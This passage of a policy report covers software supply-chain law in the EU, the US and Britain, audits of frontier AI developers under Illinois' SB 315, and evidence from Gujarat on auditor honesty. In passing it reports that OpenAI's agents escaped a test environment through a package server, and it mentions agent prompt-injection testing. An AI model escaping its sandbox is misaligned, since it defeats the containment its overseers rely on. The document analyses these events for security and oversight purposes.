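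Agents may also make some checks less laborious. Solarin and colleagues needed 30 to 60 minutes per package to work out by hand why a rebuild didn't match. After 48 packages, they gave the job to a coding agent, which investigated another 134. It had to test each explanation by correcting the suspected cause and rebuilding, and a second agent reviewed the result. If this method works on malicious packages as well as untidy ones, companies could investigate many more of the mismatches they now have to ignore.

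## What the law asks of software suppliers

Customers can refuse a suspicious software package, but they usually can't fix a flaw in a supplier's software. The European Union has therefore begun to regulate suppliers directly. The United States has relied mainly on the government's power as a buyer, and Britain on voluntary codes and a bill about essential services.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for nearly all software and connected hardware sold in the EU. It became law in December 2024 but takes effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws and severe incidents, including in products they sold earlier. The duties to design products securely and keep them secure begin on 11 December 2027. A product already on the market by then is exempt from those duties unless it is substantially modified.

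### Which AI products it covers

The Act applies to software or hardware that can connect, even indirectly, to a device or network and is supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Giving a product away to sell something else can count as commercial activity. The Act also covers remote processing if the manufacturer is responsible for developing it and the product would lose a function without it. It does not cover an online service that supports no such product. The table shows how these definitions apply to AI developers and their suppliers.

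| Item | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| A coding agent that users install and that relies on its maker's model | Yes, including the maker's servers that the agent needs |
| Another company's app built on the same model | The app, but not the model's servers, which the app's maker did not develop |
| A model that customers reach only through an online service | Generally no |
| A model sold for download with the software that runs it | Yes |
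| An open-source model that its developer doesn't monetise | No |
| A package server that customers install on their own machines | Yes |
| A public package registry | Not merely because it hosts packages |

It is less clear whether model weights sold on their own count as software. The Act defines software as the part of a system "which consists of computer code", and weights are numbers that code reads.

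The Act does little to protect model weights from theft, because its rules on remote processing don't cover the security of a manufacturer's whole network and a model under internal development is not yet on the market. The same limits apply to the test environment from which OpenAI's agents escaped, but the package server inside it was a commercial product of the kind the Act covers.

### What the manufacturer owes

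A manufacturer must begin with a written risk assessment that considers how customers will foreseeably use the product. Where relevant to those risks, the product must then:

- have no known exploitable flaws when it goes on sale;
- arrive with secure default settings, unless a business customer has agreed otherwise for a tailor-made product;
- control access, protect data and record security-related activity;
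- expose as few points of attack as possible and limit the damage if one fails;
- accept security updates, which should install automatically by default where that is appropriate.

A package server that came with one shared administrator password would probably fail the second requirement. The first requirement would not have helped against the flaws OpenAI's agents found in July, because nobody had reported them. But a manufacturer that knows AI developers use its server to contain dangerous tests would have trouble leaving that use out of its risk assessment.

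After the sale, the manufacturer must test the product regularly, fix flaws "without delay" and provide security updates, free of charge in most cases. It must also give outsiders a way to report flaws and publish information about the flaws it has fixed. These duties last for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. For example, if a package server goes on sale in March 2028 and customers expect to use it for at least five years, its maker must handle flaws until at least March 2033. An update issued in February 2033 must remain available for ten years. The maker may stop patching an old version if customers can move to the latest one without paying for it or for changes to their systems.

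The Act also requires an SBOM, but it need only cover "top-level dependencies", and the manufacturer doesn't have to publish it. The volunteer's configuration package described earlier was three or four levels down, so a compliant SBOM could omit it. The manufacturer must still take care that outside components don't compromise the product. The Act's introductory text suggests checking a component's update history, searching for it in databases of known flaws, or running extra tests. A new malicious release can pass the first two checks, as the TanStack attack showed.

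### Who checks the manufacturer

The amount of outside checking depends on the product's main function. A product doesn't move into a stricter class simply because it contains a component from that class.

| Class | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Most software, including most package servers and coding agents | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Browsers, operating systems, password managers | The manufacturer if it fully applies a recognised standard, otherwise an outside body |
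| Important, class II | Firewalls, and the software that runs virtual machines or containers | An outside body |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart-meter gateways | An EU certification scheme if the Commission requires one, otherwise as for class II |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) gives the technical descriptions of the stricter classes. A manufacturer whose product passes attaches the CE mark, which indicates that the product meets EU requirements. For ordinary software, the mark is based on the manufacturer's own declaration, like the attestations described earlier, although authorities can demand the evidence behind it.

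The classes don't closely match an AI developer's risks. Software that runs containers needs an outside assessment because many other programs depend on it for isolation, but a package server doesn't need one, even if a customer relies on it to contain dangerous tests. The Commission can add categories to the list, and servers that distribute software to thousands of machines seem a reasonable candidate. Manufacturers of open-source software in the important classes may assess it themselves if they publish the technical documentation.

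The middle of the table depends on standards that aren't final yet. As of September, the EU had published no harmonised standard, the kind that lets a manufacturer presume it complies, according to *Cyber Resilience Act* (Fermigier, 2026), a report for a French open-source site. In July the Commission proposed a two-month postponement of this year's deadlines for drafting them, as cyberresilienceact.eu (2026) reports in *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back*, but the Act's own dates have not moved. If the standards arrive late, every maker of a class I product may need an outside assessor at the same time. The Commission's guidance of July 2026 gives manufacturers more than 80 pages of explanation and examples, but the law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that it is not binding.

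### Where the AI Act takes over

The EU's AI Act has separate cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. When such software is sold as a product, it counts as meeting these requirements if it complies with the Cyber Resilience Act and the manufacturer's declaration shows the necessary level of protection. The company must still meet the AI Act's requirements for accuracy and robustness.

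The assessment normally follows the AI Act's procedure. Because that procedure could let some makers of important or critical products assess themselves, the Cyber Resilience Act applies its own stricter procedure to the cybersecurity of those makers' products.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) copied this arrangement into the AI Act without changing how the two laws interact. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* dates the new clause to 2 August 2026. The clause has little practical effect yet because the same reform postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

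The shortcut covers only high-risk systems, so a frontier developer whose coding agent complies with the Cyber Resilience Act must still meet the AI Act's separate duty to protect its general-purpose models.

### America: conditions on a sale

The United States has no comparable law for software in general. In 2020, attackers hid malware in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software, which many federal agencies used. President Biden responded in May 2021 with Executive Order 14028, which used federal purchasing to press suppliers to improve their security.

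The order led the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish version 1.1 of its Secure Software Development Framework in 2022. The framework sorts good practice into preparing the organisation, protecting the software from tampering, producing well-secured releases and responding to flaws. It describes the results companies should achieve and mostly lets them choose their methods.

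NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. It advises developers to protect weights and training data from unauthorised access or changes, and to check the integrity of data before training on it. The profile addresses AI developers' risks more directly than the Cyber Resilience Act does, but it is voluntary. President Trump revoked the executive order that led to it in January 2025, but that did not by itself withdraw the profile.

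Purchasing rules gave the main framework some force. From 2022, the White House budget office told agencies to obtain a signed attestation from suppliers of most new software. On the standard form, released in March 2024, a senior executive states that the company:

1. builds its software in secured environments;
2. makes a good-faith effort to keep its source-code supply chain trustworthy;
3. maintains provenance for its own code and outside components;
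4. checks for flaws before release and has a process for handling them.

The form doesn't require an outside audit, though lying on it can be a crime. In January 2025, Biden ordered a tougher version that would have required suppliers to submit machine-readable attestations with supporting evidence for the government to check. Trump dropped that plan in June 2025 but kept the work on NIST's framework, and NIST published a draft of version 1.2 that December.

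In January 2026 the budget office also withdrew the government-wide attestation requirement. Each agency now decides what assurance it needs based on risk, so it can ask for more assurance for a package server than for a drawing program. It may still use the form or ask for an SBOM, and it must keep an inventory of its software and hardware. A supplier has no obligations under these rules if its customers ask for nothing.

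### Britain: essential services and voluntary codes

The British government introduced its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025, and the House of Commons gave it a second reading in January 2026. As introduced, the bill extends the existing rules for essential services to large data centres and to medium and large companies that manage other organisations' IT. It also lets regulators designate a supplier as critical, even a small company, if its failure could seriously disrupt a service the rules cover. Many of the detailed duties depend on later regulations. The bill doesn't set security requirements for software products in general.

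The UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles cover a system from design to disposal, and one of them concerns the supply chain. That April, the standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification that buyers can cite in contracts. A separate voluntary code, published in May 2025, covers companies that sell software of any kind.

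### One small supplier, three jurisdictions

Elm is an invented company with 30 employees and €4 million in yearly revenue. It sells a package server that customers install on their own machines. Cedar, the invented AI developer from an earlier example, runs the server in Europe, the United States and Britain.

| Jurisdiction | Elm's duties now | What could add to them |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents | From 11 December 2027: assess risks, sell with secure settings, check components, keep an SBOM, fix flaws through the support period, assess the product and attach the CE mark |
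| United States | None under federal purchasing rules, because Cedar is a private customer | A federal agency that buys the server may ask for an attestation or an SBOM |
| Britain | None specific to this product, though Elm may follow the voluntary software code | A regulator could designate Elm as a critical supplier if it also supplies an essential service |

In America and Britain, Cedar's contract with Elm will matter more than any of these rules. Cedar could demand an SBOM, a patching deadline and a warning within hours of a suspected breach. Small suppliers can rarely refuse such terms from a large customer, but Cedar has to think to ask for them. Even if Cedar only wants the cheapest server, European law sets minimum security requirements for the version sold in Europe, and Elm would probably sell that version everywhere to avoid maintaining two.

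Elm could also run the server for its customers. If it sold only this hosted service, with nothing to install, the product rules would probably no longer apply, and Elm might be too small for the EU's and Britain's rules on service providers. Larger companies risk falling under both kinds of rules. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy complains that the Commission's guidance leaves cloud services exposed to overlapping duties under the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2, the EU's security law for essential and important organisations.

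### When a volunteer's library becomes critical

Elm's server contains dozens of open-source libraries, some maintained by a single unpaid person. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts projects that their makers don't monetise, and people who contribute code to projects they aren't responsible for. Under the Act, financial support from manufacturers such as Elm does not in itself make a project commercial.

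Open-source software stewards have lighter duties. These are organisations, such as some foundations, that give sustained support to software intended for commercial use and keep it viable. A steward must have a documented security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some exploited flaws and incidents. It can't attach the CE mark, and authorities can't fine it. A volunteer acting alone can't be a steward, because the definition covers only legal persons.

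The commercial user has the duty to repair. If Elm finds a flaw in a volunteer's library, it must tell the maintainer, fix the flaw in its own product and share any fix it writes. Suppose 200 companies sell products containing the library, and a fix takes 40 hours. If every company repairs its own copy, the total is 8,000 hours. If one company shares its fix and the others each need an hour to install it, the total is about 240 hours, plus the maintainer's time.

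Private copies also continue to cost money, because a company has to merge later changes into its own version. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, discusses this expense in part of its podcast *CRA Deadlines & the True Cost of Open Source Compliance* (2026).

There is a good argument for placing the duty on commercial users, because they chose the library, earn money from it, and know what would break if it failed. A volunteer who gave code away and promised nothing could respond to a legal duty by no longer maintaining it, and an unmaintained library is worse for security than one that is maintained slowly.

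But the Act doesn't require Elm to pay for the maintainer's time. If all 200 companies send reports, questionnaires and slightly different fixes, the volunteer will have more unpaid work. Project Glasswing has already shown the limits of sending maintainers more reports. The Act will help where companies send working fixes and somebody has time to review them. It will help less with flaws reported to a maintainer in confidence, because the companies using the library don't know about them yet.

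The Act allows one way to share the cost, by letting the Commission set up voluntary programmes to assess open-source software. Manufacturers, users or governments could pay for the assessments, and one assessment could then replace many questionnaires. Fermigier reported in September that no such programme existed yet. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also complains that the guidance doesn't make clear that incidental help leaves companies free of steward duties, which may make them hesitate to support projects directly. That fear seems exaggerated, because the definition of a steward requires systematic and sustained support.

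AI developers fall largely outside this arrangement when they use open-source software only to train models or run online services. If a developer uses the volunteer's configuration package in a training cluster but not in any product, the Act does not require it to repair the package or share a fix, even though it may depend on the package as heavily as Elm's customers depend on theirs. A duty on commercial users would be fairer if it also covered large companies that use such software internally. A shared fund for maintainers would avoid adding to their unpaid work.

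### The cost of complying

Small companies have the strongest case against these duties, because much of the work costs about the same whatever a company's size. Suppose the risk assessment, documentation and extra testing cost €120,000 in the first year. That would be 3% of revenue for Elm, but 0.03% for a competitor with revenue of €400 million. A small supplier might leave the European market or sell itself to a larger company, and customers would then have fewer suppliers.

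Under the Act, small companies may use a simplified form for their technical documentation and should pay lower fees for outside assessments. Neither measure reduces the engineering work of fixing flaws for five years, which is probably the larger expense. That work also has the clearest benefit to customers, so lawmakers have more reason to subsidise it than to waive the requirement.

Most evidence on the law's total cost comes from forecasts rather than measurement. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2022, it estimated compliance costs of up to about €29 billion, roughly 2% of the market's €1,485 billion in revenue. It expected the law to reduce companies' losses from incidents by €180–290 billion a year. By these figures, the law could fall well short of its promised benefits and still be worthwhile. But the Commission was assessing its own proposal, and its estimate depends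 on how many incidents better products would prevent, which nobody could observe in advance.

Muncaster (2026), in *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*, reports an OpenSSF warning that 66% of open-source practitioners were unaware of the Act's deadline and not ready for it. The figure probably overstates the legal problem, since many of these practitioners have no obligations under the Act. It is more worrying for companies like Elm, which may be counting on open-source maintainers to answer their questions by December 2027.

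The American experience doesn't show whether such duties are worth their cost. The Trump administration called the attestation process unproven and burdensome when it withdrew the requirement. The forms recorded what suppliers said about their practices. To find out whether the attestations improved security, agencies would also have needed records of which suppliers' products attackers had broken into.

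## How an audit of an AI developer works

An audit goes further than a supplier's attestation because someone other than the company examines the evidence for a statement and reports whether the evidence supports it. How much a reader learns from the report depends on which statement the auditor chose and how much of the company the auditor could examine.

Suppose Cedar, the invented AI developer, has published the stricter version of its framework, which includes the sentence "no more than 20 people can copy model weights, and a second person approves each copy." Cedar hires an auditor to check it.

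### From a sentence to a finding

The auditor first establishes what the claim means. "People" may or may not include contractors, or engineers who share an automated account. "Can" may mean that Cedar permits it or that its machines make it possible. "Model weights" may mean only the model that customers use, or also research models, unfinished versions and customer-specific variants. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about a company's best-behaved system and still mislead if the company runs a riskier one elsewhere. Cedar and the auditor agree on the broad reading of all three terms, covering the whole past year.

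Next they turn the sentence into things that somebody can check. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, describe this as translating a framework into controls and checking whether the company has put each one in place. For Cedar there might be four:

- the access list never has more than 20 names;
- the storage system refuses to copy weights for anyone else;
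- it refuses any copy that lacks a second person's approval;
- somebody reviews the list every six months.

The two sides then agree on what the auditor can access. The auditor can learn how Cedar means to govern itself from organisation charts and policies, what its staff do from internal reports and interviews, and what is technically possible from the systems themselves. For this claim, the auditor needs the storage system's settings and logs. The contract should also cover how the auditor may keep notes, what the auditor may publish and who settles disputes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods, widen the inquiry in response to what they find, and count an unjustified refusal of access against the company.

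Suppose a developer's staff copied model weights 1,500 times last year, and 75 of those copies lacked the required second approval. An auditor who checks 60 copies at random has about a 4% chance of missing all 75. If only 15 lacked approval, the chance of missing them all rises to about 54%. A sample can show whether staff generally follow the rule, but a thief needs only one copy. The auditor should therefore use a program to check all 1,500 log entries against the approvals, which takes little effort. The auditor should also take the logs directly from the storage system, because the developer could alter an extract before handing it over.

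Interviews can reveal facts missing from the documents. The auditor asks an engineer what happens if a training run crashes while all 20 people on the list are asleep. The engineer mentions an emergency account that can copy weights without a second approval. Forty engineers who are not on the list know its password. Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior management, though others may censor themselves.

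The auditor now tests the safeguard by watching an engineer who isn't on the list try to copy weights. The system blocks the attempt, but the engineer then succeeds through the emergency account.

The auditor grades the findings so that Cedar knows what to repair first. Each grade should depend on what an attacker could do with the weakness and how much else would have to go wrong. The auditor has also found that the access list had 23 names for nine days in March. This broke the promise, but a thief would still have needed two accounts, so the grade is low. The emergency account deserves the highest grade because one stolen password is enough. At the 0.5% yearly risk per person used earlier, a thief has about an 18% chance of getting that password from at least one of the 40 engineers, compared with about a 0.4% chance of success when 20 people have access and two must approve.

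Cedar can correct factual errors in the draft report, and the auditor records Cedar's objections. The final version should state what the auditor examined and left out, the reasoning for its conclusions, how much confidence they deserve, and what Cedar should change. After Cedar closes the emergency account, the auditor tries to use it again. Homewood and colleagues also discuss a stronger follow-up, in which a company delays certain steps in developing or releasing models until it complies in key areas.

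### Three audits of the same claim

Cedar could have bought a narrower audit or a more aggressive one. A procedural audit checks whether the company followed its stated process, and a substantive audit checks whether the safeguard works. In a penetration test, hired attackers try to break into the company's systems. The three conclusions in the table could all be true of Cedar in the same month.

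| Kind of audit | What the auditors do | What they conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Compare the access list, approvals and review dates with the framework | Cedar followed its process, apart from some missing approvals and nine days in March |
| Substantive | Look for every account that can copy weights, and try accounts that should not be able to | The limit does not work, because 60 people can copy the weights |
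| Penetration test | Attack Cedar as a criminal group might, within agreed limits | The testers reached the weights in 16 days without using any of those 60 people's accounts |

In this example, the testers took over a build engineer's laptop and added a few lines to the training program, which can read the model's weights. The attack would have worked even if Cedar's statement had been entirely true.

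A penetration test is a poor way to check the claim that only 20 people have access to the weights. Testers who get in by another route may never learn about the emergency account, and testers who fail to get in haven't shown that the claim is true. Brundage and colleagues add that even a realistic simulation of a state's hackers may fail where the real ones would succeed. Testers are best at finding combinations of small weaknesses that aren't on any list of controls. They should aim for a decoy file stored beside the weights, so that a successful test doesn't leave a stray copy of the weights.

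None of the three settles whether 20 is low enough. That question belongs in what Homewood and colleagues call an adequacy review, which examines whether a framework and the way a company carries it out are enough for the risks. They distinguish it from a compliance review, which takes the framework as given.

### What Illinois will require

Illinois' SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer if that is later, the company must hire an auditor every year. The law sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The duty to have a framework starts on the same day as the audit requirement, so the first auditors may have only a few months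 of conduct to examine.

The Illinois statute disqualifies an auditor if either the auditor or the developer has a financial interest in the other, and it bars the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The statute doesn't define a financial interest, so it's unclear whether a firm that owns shares in the developer through an index fund can audit it. It also doesn't expressly stop the audit firm from selling the developer other services. The auditor must be competent, which includes having experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

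Auditors get access to everything "reasonably necessary", including the full text of anything the developer redacted before publication. In return, the developer may insist that they read documents on its premises, and may restrict their note-taking and copying. The report must include:

- whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law's section on frameworks;
- any material departures, the reasons for them and recommendations;
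- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out their duties;
- the auditors' names, methods and conflicts of interest, and the kinds of information they reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. It must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward. The officials can ask for access, but this too is subject to redactions. Another clause exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to hold some. The law includes no procedure for officials to obtain unredacted reports without the developer's agreement or a lawsuit.

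The developer writes the public summary, and nobody has to confirm that it is fair. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the auditor do so. Cooley warns developers that audit reports could guide regulators' investigations and become evidence in court, which gives developers a reason to redact heavily. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites a Reuters report from October on a dispute over what independent reviews of AI companies should make public.

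METR calls the audit procedural because the statute doesn't require the auditor to assess whether a model is safe. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the framework and published the required reports on its models, including summaries of its risk assessments. A developer could still pass if an assessment followed the framework but wrongly concluded that a model was harmless. The act limits the audit to one section, which doesn't include the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, although Cooley describes the audit as covering the whole act.

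How deeply the audit examines weight security therefore depends largely on the developer's own wording. Because Cedar wrote that no more than 20 people "can" copy weights, the emergency account is a departure from the framework, and a careful auditor would look for it. If Cedar had written that it "maintains a list of authorised staff", the auditor could confirm that the list exists and stop there. The law also requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found no sufficiently detailed accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI. Unless somebody writes them before 2028, one auditor may test the storage system while another only reads the access list, and both will be able to say they followed the law.

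### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes that auditors examine the company as a whole, including misuse of its models, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Auditors would measure the company against laws and good industry practice as well as its own promises, so it would gain less by making those promises vague.

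The main reason to audit the whole company is that accurate findings about one part can mislead people about the rest. A developer may protect its public product well while leaving the model weights or the training machines exposed. Safeguards that work separately may fail in combination, and a small settings change can make a finding out of date. An audit of OpenAI's public products in June 2026 could have been correct in every detail and still missed the package server that OpenAI's agents were already using to reach the internet.

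The proposal defines four levels of assurance, so readers know how far to trust an audit. The costs are rough guesses by Brundage and colleagues.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can see | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | One system's answers, with filters on or off, plus some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says |
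| 2: moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Part of the models' inner workings, logs, decision records, past incidents and staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and nobody is deceiving them |
| 3: high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models in full, and any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works and nobody has tampered with the hardware |
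| 4: very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident records from the hardware, and sites they inspect at short notice | Very little beyond well-studied cryptography |

At level 1, auditors would probably accept a signed statement that 20 people have access to Cedar's weights. At level 2, they would check records and ask engineers how copying works in practice, which is how auditors found the emergency account. At level 3, they would monitor the access list all year. At level 4, they would assume that Cedar might be lying and look for a second storage system that it never mentioned.

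Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the companies closest to the leading edge. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, though they thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 if large investments began soon. They envision using level 4 for purposes such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. The Illinois audit doesn't match any single level. In some respects it gives auditors more access to documents and internal controls than level 1 does, but it doesn't require them to test a model.

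Level 2 would cost Cedar about 0.14% of its $700 million revenue, which is modest for a company whose main asset is a file that could be copied. In December 2025, actual practice was still some way short of level 2. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. They knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that could sell or carry out audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have an interest in demand for audits. This is a stronger reason to question how much auditing they recommend than to doubt their account of what each level can detect.

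They also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review them again after a major release or incident, and monitor fast-changing settings automatically. OpenAI's agents escaped through the rebuilt package server about two days after it came online, so a yearly audit could easily have missed the entire period when the server was dangerous.

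### Evaluators and certificates that already exist

Developers already buy or accept several kinds of outside checking, most of which would tell a reader little about who can copy the weights.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer should bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model, and at least every six months for its most capable ones. It may skip them for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. As METR describes the Code, evaluators should have adequate computing power and staff, and the recommended minimum is 20 business days with the model before release. Where security allows, they may also get a version with few safeguards and access to the model's inner workings. This is substantive testing of what the model could do to the world. Illinois' auditors instead check the company's paperwork and controls, so a developer covered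 by both regimes would get two quite different examinations.

Anthropic is certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security, and to the AI management standard mentioned earlier. SOC 2 is a report in which an accountant examines a service company's controls. A "type 1" report covers their design on one date, and a "type 2" report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The scope of a certification or SOC 2 report matters more than having one, because a company can leave systems out. A customer who wants to know whether model weights are covered would need to ask whether the scope includes the machines that store them.

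AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents from the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC). According to the audit firm Schellman, AIUC first helps a company seeking certification close gaps, then tests its agent with realistic attacks, such as planting malicious instructions in what it reads or trying to make it leak data. Schellman then audits the evidence. Zeltser reports that AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, which suits products that change often. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* similarly combines adversarial testing with an audit. AIUC's dual role is a weakness, because it helps companies prepare for tests that it then runs itself, though using a separate auditor reduces the problem.

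| Check | What it could say about "only 20 people can copy the weights" | How far it reaches into suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| EU evaluators | Almost nothing, because they test the model's risks | Hardly at all |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Whether Cedar manages access in an orderly way, if the weights are in scope | Checks how Cedar manages its suppliers, without auditing them |
| SOC 2 type 2 | Whether the limit worked in the cases tested, if Cedar lists it as a control | Often leaves out suppliers' own controls |
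| AIUC-1 | Little, because it tests how agents behave | Requires checks on vendors |
| Illinois audit | Whether Cedar kept its promise | Only as far as Cedar's framework does |

The vendor requirement in AIUC-1 appears in *AIUC-1 Pre-Certification*, a page from a company that sells preparation for the audit. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises auditors of companies that use AI to check that the companies assess the risks of their model providers, and to ask staff what they do when a provider updates or retrains a model. For services that combine several companies' models, its *Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* also call for assessing dependencies and the connected models.

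Even this guidance is easiest to apply to suppliers with a contract. The volunteer whose configuration package runs inside Cedar's training program isn't a vendor, has never received a questionnaire and may not appear on any list that an auditor sees. The auditor would have to use the tools described earlier to work out what the training program installs, and then check whether Cedar examines new versions before they run. None of the certificates guarantees this check, so a customer that wants it should write it into the scope of the audit.

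### When the auditor becomes a way in

An auditor with deep access to a developer is also a worthwhile target for attackers. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The figure covers third parties in general, so it doesn't show how risky auditors are. However, outside testers have already caused problems for an AI developer. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in test environments that an outside partner had built.

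The security risk of an audit depends on what access the auditor needs. Thorough testing can require access to a model's internal calculations, which *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) identifies as the most informative kind of access and the riskiest. With enough of this information, an evaluator might reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. The paper proposes keeping the weights on the developer's servers and having evaluators send requests to those servers or work on site. The developer can then limit and record what evaluators take out, although this doesn't remove the risk of reconstruction.

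An auditor can check who is able to copy the weights without having access to the model, but needs logs, settings and network diagrams that together reveal Cedar's weaknesses. If the same firm audits several developers, a thief who breaks into it could learn the weaknesses of several developers at once. Homewood and colleagues suggest measures from other sensitive industries, including background checks, supervised reading rooms, records of every file a reviewer opens, and splitting the work so that no reviewer sees everything. An auditor should also test the storage system through a Cedar employee's account, as in the example, because giving the auditor a personal account that could copy weights would add a twenty-first person with that ability.

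These precautions can weaken the audit. An auditor who may not take notes will struggle to compare this year's settings with last year's, and a second auditor can't repeat work that left no record. The Illinois law lets the developer impose such limits and names nobody to decide whether they go too far. Brundage and colleagues propose quick independent mediation. As a reasonable compromise, the auditors could keep detailed notes on a locked machine at Cedar that only they can open, and store a copy of each log's hash elsewhere. They could later prove that nobody had altered the evidence, and a thief who broke into their offices would find only hashes.

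Technology may eventually ease the conflict. Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute have tried a system that runs a test inside sealed hardware, so the evaluator doesn't see the model and the developer doesn't see the questions. Brundage and colleagues report that this has worked only on small models not in commercial use. To start with, a well-vetted auditor working in a supervised room is enough to check claims about access lists and approvals.

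## What is known about whether audits work

A well-vetted auditor with good access can still write a false report, and has a reason to if the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

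### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 a court order has required many of the state's more polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the regulator. The court expected some dishonesty, so audit teams must requalify every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator can ban firms that file false reports. Plants could still buy a report for as little as $200, even though proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about $800.

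The researchers took 473 plants, picked 233 of them at random and changed four things for those plants:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900. Other plants reported paying $480 on average.
3. Engineering colleges re-checked a random fifth of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
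4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned more than the rest.

Near the end, the colleges also re-measured a sample of the other 240 plants, which still hired their own auditors.

| Measure | Plant hires the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | 5% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
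| Dust readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a made-up number attracts little attention. Auditors hired by the plants reported 93% of dust readings as within the limit, but re-checks found 59% above it.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the researchers had assigned them to the plant. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved, beyond any effect of bringing in better ones.

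Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). For one common measure of water pollution, that is equivalent to about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with an average of 191 and a limit of 30. This result is less secure than the one on false reports, because a few very dirty plants account for much of the fall, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. Duflo and colleagues say the dirtiest plants cut pollution most because honest reports were likely to bring them a serious penalty. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit.

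The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to earn a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The researchers doubt that higher fees alone would have worked, since an auditor whom nobody checks can pocket the extra money. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years if the re-checkers began colluding with auditors.

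### What carries over to AI developers

Auditors have the same incentive to please a paying client in both settings, and there is evidence of it outside India. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the first agency had more business at stake. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Illinois kept that arrangement in its law on frontier developers.

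A central fund could pay for AI audits without much difficulty. Random assignment is harder because very few firms could audit a frontier developer, whereas Gujarat had between 34 and 42 participating audit firms a year. Auditors also need months to learn how such a company works, so changing them every year would waste much of that effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex clients. A three-year term that the developer cannot end early would preserve most of the auditor's independence.

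The re-checks used on factories work for only part of a security audit. A factory that exceeds its limit in March is probably still exceeding it ten days later, so a second visit can expose a false reading. Some security facts also persist, so a second team can pull Cedar's access list again, retry its emergency account, or compare a published package with its source code. But an intruder who copied the weights in March may have left by April and deleted the logs. A second auditor who finds nothing in the same incomplete records adds little assurance.

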